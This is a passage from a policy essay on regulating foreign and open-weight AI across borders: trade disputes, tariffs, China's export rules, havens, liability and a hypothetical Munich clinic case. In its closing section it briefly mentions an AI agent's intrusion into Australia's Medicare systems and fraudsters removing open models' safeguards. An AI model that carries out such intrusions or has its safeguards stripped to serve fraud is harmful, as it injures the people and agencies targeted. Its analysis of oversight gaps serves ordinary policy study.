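A country that breaks WTO rules today faces little risk of a binding judgment. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body for years, and since December 2019 the body has been unable to hear new appeals. The losing country can therefore prevent a final ruling by filing an appeal that no one can hear. The EU, China, Japan and others have agreed on a substitute appeals process for disputes among themselves, but the United States hasn't joined.

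American tariffs are a more immediate threat to foreign digital rules. Section 301 of a 1974 trade law lets the president impose them on countries whose practices the government finds unreasonable or discriminatory, without waiting for a WTO ruling. In June 2026, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on EU countries planning new taxes on digital services (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). On 21 July, 25 members of Congress urged him to open trade investigations into the EU's technology rules (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*). Two days later, the EU fined Google €890 million under its competition rules for large platforms. The next day, Trump announced an investigation and predicted that the fines on American companies would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*).

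The United States also writes its demands into trade deals. Jose cites an analysis of recent tariff agreements with nine partners, which found that Washington threatened higher tariffs on other goods as it sought promises on data flows, digital taxes and equal treatment of American digital products, and offered no matching access in return. Some of these deals lack the usual exceptions. Indonesia, which has accepted such a framework, blocked Grok in January over sexualised images. A government would find such a block harder to defend without a public-morals exception.

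Even a signed agreement gives limited protection. On 1 July 2026, the United States declined to renew the USMCA, citing its "shortcomings" (Van Dyk, 2026, *U.S. declines CUSMA renewal, cites deal's 'shortcomings'*). The agreement stays in force until 2036, with a review every year, and its digital chapter still binds all three countries. The US trade office was already collecting public comments for the next review in October (Neuffer, 2026, *USTR initiates next stage of USMCA review*), and the yearly reviews give American technology companies a regular chance to ask for more. Meanwhile, the United States was charging a 50% tariff on about $20 billion of Canadian goods (Mendoza, 2026, *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review*).

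Antigua won its case against the United States but collected almost nothing. The United States can penalize another country for its rules without bringing a case. A government drafting a law on foreign agents therefore has to consider who makes them as well as what the GATS allows. The EU's AI Office gained its power to fine model providers nine days after Trump announced his investigation, and most of the largest providers it supervises are American.

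## What can a country do about open models and agents run from havens?

Trade agreements and tariff threats matter when a foreign company sells AI to a country's residents. But people can use an open-weight model without buying it from anyone. A user in Munich can download the file once and run every later prompt on a computer there, so no foreign provider can cut the user off and no network operator sees the traffic cross a border. Operators who want to sell a service that a country forbids can run it from a state that won't interfere. In both cases, the government can act only on the people and companies still within its reach.

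### How strong and how common are open models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag from the date a closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, the time since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which had the same score. The Commerce Department barred foreigners from Fable three days after its release. Amazon published Ergo's parameters on 1 December, so less than six months after the order, anyone abroad could download an American model with the same overall score.

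The government's worry about Fable was hacking, where open models lag further behind. Barry compares models for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and ranks GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, highest among the open ones.

People also use these models for paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that built Anthropic's revenue. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in August, eight of the top ten models by volume on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were open-weight, and Chinese companies built seven of them. In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, although open models reached finished products less often. Mozilla campaigns for open software,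 and OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around on price, so these figures probably overstate how much the wider economy uses open models.

Many users of open models rent them from hosting companies, because the largest models need a server full of expensive chips. According to Cloutier and colleagues, the American host Fireworks processes over 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, about twice what OpenAI's programming interface handled in late March. A court can serve an order on a host with a local office, even if it can't serve one on the model's developer. When a model is small enough to fit on one chip, users can run it themselves, and there is no such company to approach.

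### Only the developer's country can stop a release

Blocking downloads works poorly. China has blocked the model-sharing site Hugging Face since 2023, but Chinese developers use mirror sites. Britain's blocks on piracy sites changed behaviour partly because people return to those sites whenever they want another film, whereas someone who wants a model has to get past the block only once to download it.

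The United States considered a ban on Chinese open-weight models in the summer of 2026. Nvidia and 24 other companies signed a letter in favour of open models. *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026) notes that no signatory sells access to a closed frontier model, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. It was relying on narrower measures such as procurement bans. A listing would have done little to stop downloads, because it restricts what Americans send to a company, not what they receive from it.

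The developer's own government can act before publication, and China's draft export rules give it a say over most of the leading Chinese models. According to Rong (2026), in the Chinese magazine *South Reviews*, the draft restricts a model that meets any one of several conditions:

- Its training took at least 10^26 calculations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

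Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten.

Companies can comply with these rules easily by releasing their models openly. The commerce ministry has promised automatic licences for open releases, so a company can publish almost as soon as it files (CCTV News, 2026). ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so it qualifies for neither these licences nor the exemption for public technology. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, registered open releases within a week of the announcement, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

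The draft therefore treats publishing a model to the whole world more leniently than installing a private copy for one foreign customer. This also removes much of the conflict with Berlin's privacy regulator, because if DeepSeek publishes its next model, a German company can run it on German servers without a licence from Beijing.

China would still ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and of models trained on the state's "core data". Xinhua (2026) reported in August that the White House had left American open-weight models out of its voluntary testing before release, though it may add them if they become much more capable. Neither of the two main producers is blocking open releases, and countries that import the models have no say in the decision.

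### Do AI havens exist?

In *Offshore*, the security scholar Brian Nussbaum (2023) predicted that strict AI laws would push operators offshore, as tax and banking laws have done with money. He imagines a firm that sells election misinformation, with a holding company in Bermuda, an algorithm licensed from Ireland, a rented data centre in Brazil and profits sent to Guernsey. Shipowners already register vessels in Panama and Liberia to avoid costly safety and labour rules. Nussbaum argues that software should be even harder to hold to a country's rules than ships, which are huge and which anyone can track.

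United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (Marwala, 2026) makes the same prediction about developers who face strict safety tests, but doesn't name a country that any have moved to. The clearest relocation so far is by Manus, which makes one of the agents in the flight-booking test. It moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and Meta agreed in December to buy it for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. China opened an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the sale in April 2026. Manus announced in August that the deal was over. According to Rong, Manus moved so that it could sell technology developed in China to an American buyer, so the case is weak evidence that safety rules drive companies away. It is better evidence that a home government can still restrict a company after it has left.

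The Chinese companies that rent chips in South-East Asia went there for computing power, and again lax AI rules don't seem to have attracted them. A state can also be a haven without trying to attract anyone. Malta's courts shield its gambling companies, and the United States already works like a haven for Clearview when European regulators pursue it.

An operator looking for a new haven would want courts like Malta's and a government that doesn't help foreign police. It would also need electricity, fast connections, advanced chips, and banks that can take money from customers abroad. These needs conflict, because the United States controls exports of the chips and can threaten to cut off the banks. If the operator sells to foreigners, gatekeepers in their countries can also act against it. Havens are therefore likely to suit crime, propaganda and other activities that don't need paying customers.

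Open models also make havens less necessary. A criminal can run one on a rented server in almost any country, or at home, and secure hardware can keep even the server's owner from seeing which agent is running.

A country can regulate whoever uses an AI model on its territory, wherever the model came from. Shipping offers a precedent. A Liberian flag is valuable only because other countries let Liberian ships into port. Since 1982, European port authorities have inspected foreign ships under a joint scheme, and they detain unsafe ones whatever their flag.

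### Duties on the people who use the model

The EU AI Act places duties on deployers. Once the postponed rules start, a company that uses a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, monitor its performance and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system appears dangerous, the company must stop using it and tell the authorities.

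An open model may come with no instructions for high-risk use and no provider who will answer questions. Under Article 25, anyone who gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose takes over the provider's duties, including testing and technical documentation. If a Munich firm turns Kimi into a tool for scoring job applicants, the regulator can treat the firm as the provider. This gives the regulator a provider inside the EU, but the firm may struggle to meet these duties because it may not know what the model learned in training.

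Victims can't claim compensation under the Act, but they can under a new EU directive on defective products, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026. The directive counts software as a product, and if the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative. It exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, but a company that builds such software into a product is liable for damage caused by the software's defects. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so claims for negligence depend on each country's law.

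Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This includes people who retrain an open model. The section doesn't make anyone liable by itself. A victim still has to prove that the defendant breached the older duty, listed in a California Assembly analysis of the bill, not to injure other people or their property. Defendants may still dispute causation, argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, or blame someone else. The law firm Baker McKenzie expects disputes over whether a party supplied only a component, and a model's developer would be well placed to argue that it did.

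Courts may reach the same result without a statute. In a 2024 Canadian case, Air Canada refused a discount that its chatbot had promised a customer. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

### Should the law treat software as an agent?

When one person (the agent) acts for another (the principal), agency law determines who is responsible. The agent has actual authority to do what the principal asked, plus whatever the agent reasonably believes the principal wanted. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give the example of an assistant told at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by 9 a.m. The assistant picks a $150 courier over a $75 one. The employer never mentioned price, but the choice was reasonable, so it was probably within the assistant's authority.

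This test is hard to apply to software because it depends on what the agent reasonably believed, and a court can't question a model about its beliefs. If a clinic's AI agent orders €50,000 of the wrong drug, a court deciding whether the order fell within the agent's authority can instead look at what the clinic permitted the software to do and how the clinic presented it to the supplier. Baker McKenzie says agency law raises these practical questions.

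Desai and Riedl want the law to use agency only as an analogy. The law protects human agents who stay within their authority from various kinds of liability, and Desai and Riedl fear that treating software as a legal agent would lead to legal personhood and shield the companies behind it. Arbel and colleagues' proposal for AI-run corporations with limited liability is close to what they fear. For a border authority, Desai and Riedl's position is the safer starting point, because it keeps responsibility with a person or company that the state can find.

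One proposal is to control agents mainly through engineering. A website can limit what an agent may do through its programming interface, which accepts requests from other software, and developers can train an agent to put its user's interests first. Only the interface limits hold against an open model, because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it, but the website still controls its interface.

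### Licences, banks and platforms

Doctors and financial advisers already need licences to work, and they remain responsible for the tools they use. The EU's securities regulator told investment firms in 2024 that their managers are responsible for decisions whether a person or an AI tool makes them. Regulators can inspect licence holders' records and revoke their licences without help from the model's developer. Some places have gone further and reserved the work for licence holders. In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering AI therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. It allows licensed therapists to use AI mainly for administrative support.

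Banks must also refuse some business, starting with customers they can't identify. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to repay most people who are tricked into sending money to scammers, up to £85,000 a case, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost equally. This gives both firms a reason to stop suspicious payments, including those that an AI agent persuaded someone to make. The rule doesn't cover payments sent abroad, but if a foreign fraudster collects through a British account, a British firm may still have to pay.

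EU legislators agreed on a similar measure for online platforms in November 2025. A platform that leaves a scam online after someone reports it would have to compensate the banks that refunded the victims. Nussbaum expected governments to deputise large technology companies in this way, as they have deputised banks to fight money laundering, and warned that the results might be no better than the banks' modest ones.

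### A clinic in Munich

Suppose a private clinic in Munich downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it on its own server. An agent built on the model reads patients' records and drafts treatment plans. It recommends the usual dose of a blood thinner for a patient with failing kidneys. A doctor signs the plan without checking, and the patient has a serious bleed.

| Who | Why they might have to answer | What German authorities can do |
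|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Signed the plan without checking the dose | Discipline the doctor, or suspend the licence in a serious case |
| Clinic | Owes patients care of the accepted standard, and gave the model a medical purpose | Inspect it, take the logs, stop the use, seize or disable the software |
| Local software firm, if one sold the agent | Manufacturer of the medical software | Order a recall from every customer |
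| The model's developer in China | Published the model | Issue a public warning |

The patient's best claim is against the clinic. German law requires it to treat patients to the accepted professional standard, and a doctor who relies on a program meets that standard only by checking what matters. The law also presumes an error when harm comes from a risk the clinic could fully control. Courts have applied this rule to faulty equipment, but whether it covers a model's advice is unsettled.

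EU law treats software intended to guide treatment as a medical device. The Chinese developer offered a general-purpose model, so the clinic gave it its medical purpose. Clinics may make devices for their own use if they document them properly and can justify not buying an equivalent one. A clinic that set up a downloaded model in a weekend would probably not meet those conditions. If a local software firm sold the clinic the agent, the firm would have needed approval for it, and the patient could claim against the firm as the manufacturer.

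A claim against the developer faces more obstacles. Open licences usually disclaim liability, and the new directive exempts free software supplied outside commercial activity. The patient could argue that a company that sells access to a model also has commercial reasons for publishing it. Even if a German court agreed, the patient would still have to collect the money in China.

A regulator can take a clinic's copy of an open model, but it can't carry out an ordinary recall because nobody has a list of the clinics that downloaded the model. The manufacturer of a faulty pump, by contrast, usually knows which hospitals bought it. Other clinics would keep using the model until they heard the warning.

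The regulator can test an open model more easily than a closed foreign one. It can run the same patient record through the same model file and see whether the error recurs, without the developer's help. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, has argued in defending China's export policy that testing a model costs far less than training one, so many more institutions can do it. The account has an interest in promoting Chinese open models, but this claim is correct.

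### Whom the duties miss

A user who is the offender, such as a fraudster running an open model at home, won't keep logs for the regulator or appoint anyone to oversee the model, and can remove its safeguards. If the fraudster is in the country, the police can seize the computer, but usually only after the harm is done. Open models' lag in hacking ability helps a little. If they reach a given level six or seven months after closed models, defenders can use that time to find and repair weaknesses, but only if developers give them early access to the closed models, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

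Small users are a different problem because they may want to obey the law but not know how. In Mozilla's survey, 18% of developers said difficulty evaluating or comparing models was an obstacle, and a dentist or village accountant would probably find it harder. If the law makes small users responsible for models they can't assess, some will buy from a large company that takes on part of the risk, and others will quietly keep using the free model.

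Regulators could save users such as clinics some of the work of checking models by testing popular open ones and publishing the hash of each version that passed. A clinic could then check its copy against the list in minutes. The list would be more dependable than one for hosted models, because a downloaded file doesn't change unless somebody changes it. But any retrained copy has a new hash, so the list would soon be long.

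Regulation barely reaches private use. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who asks a model running on their laptop about chest pains has no clinic to sue or licence holder to complain about, and few people would want the state to inspect laptops to prevent such use.

The duties help least when an agent causes harm from abroad and nobody in the country deployed it. Australia learned about the Medicare breach only because OpenAI reported it. Someone running an open model on a rented server overseas might have told no one. Prosecutors would have had no company to charge under Australia's planned "failure to prevent" offence, unless they blamed whoever published the model. Services Australia would have had to notice the intrusion in its own logs, and the police would have had to ask the server's host country for help.
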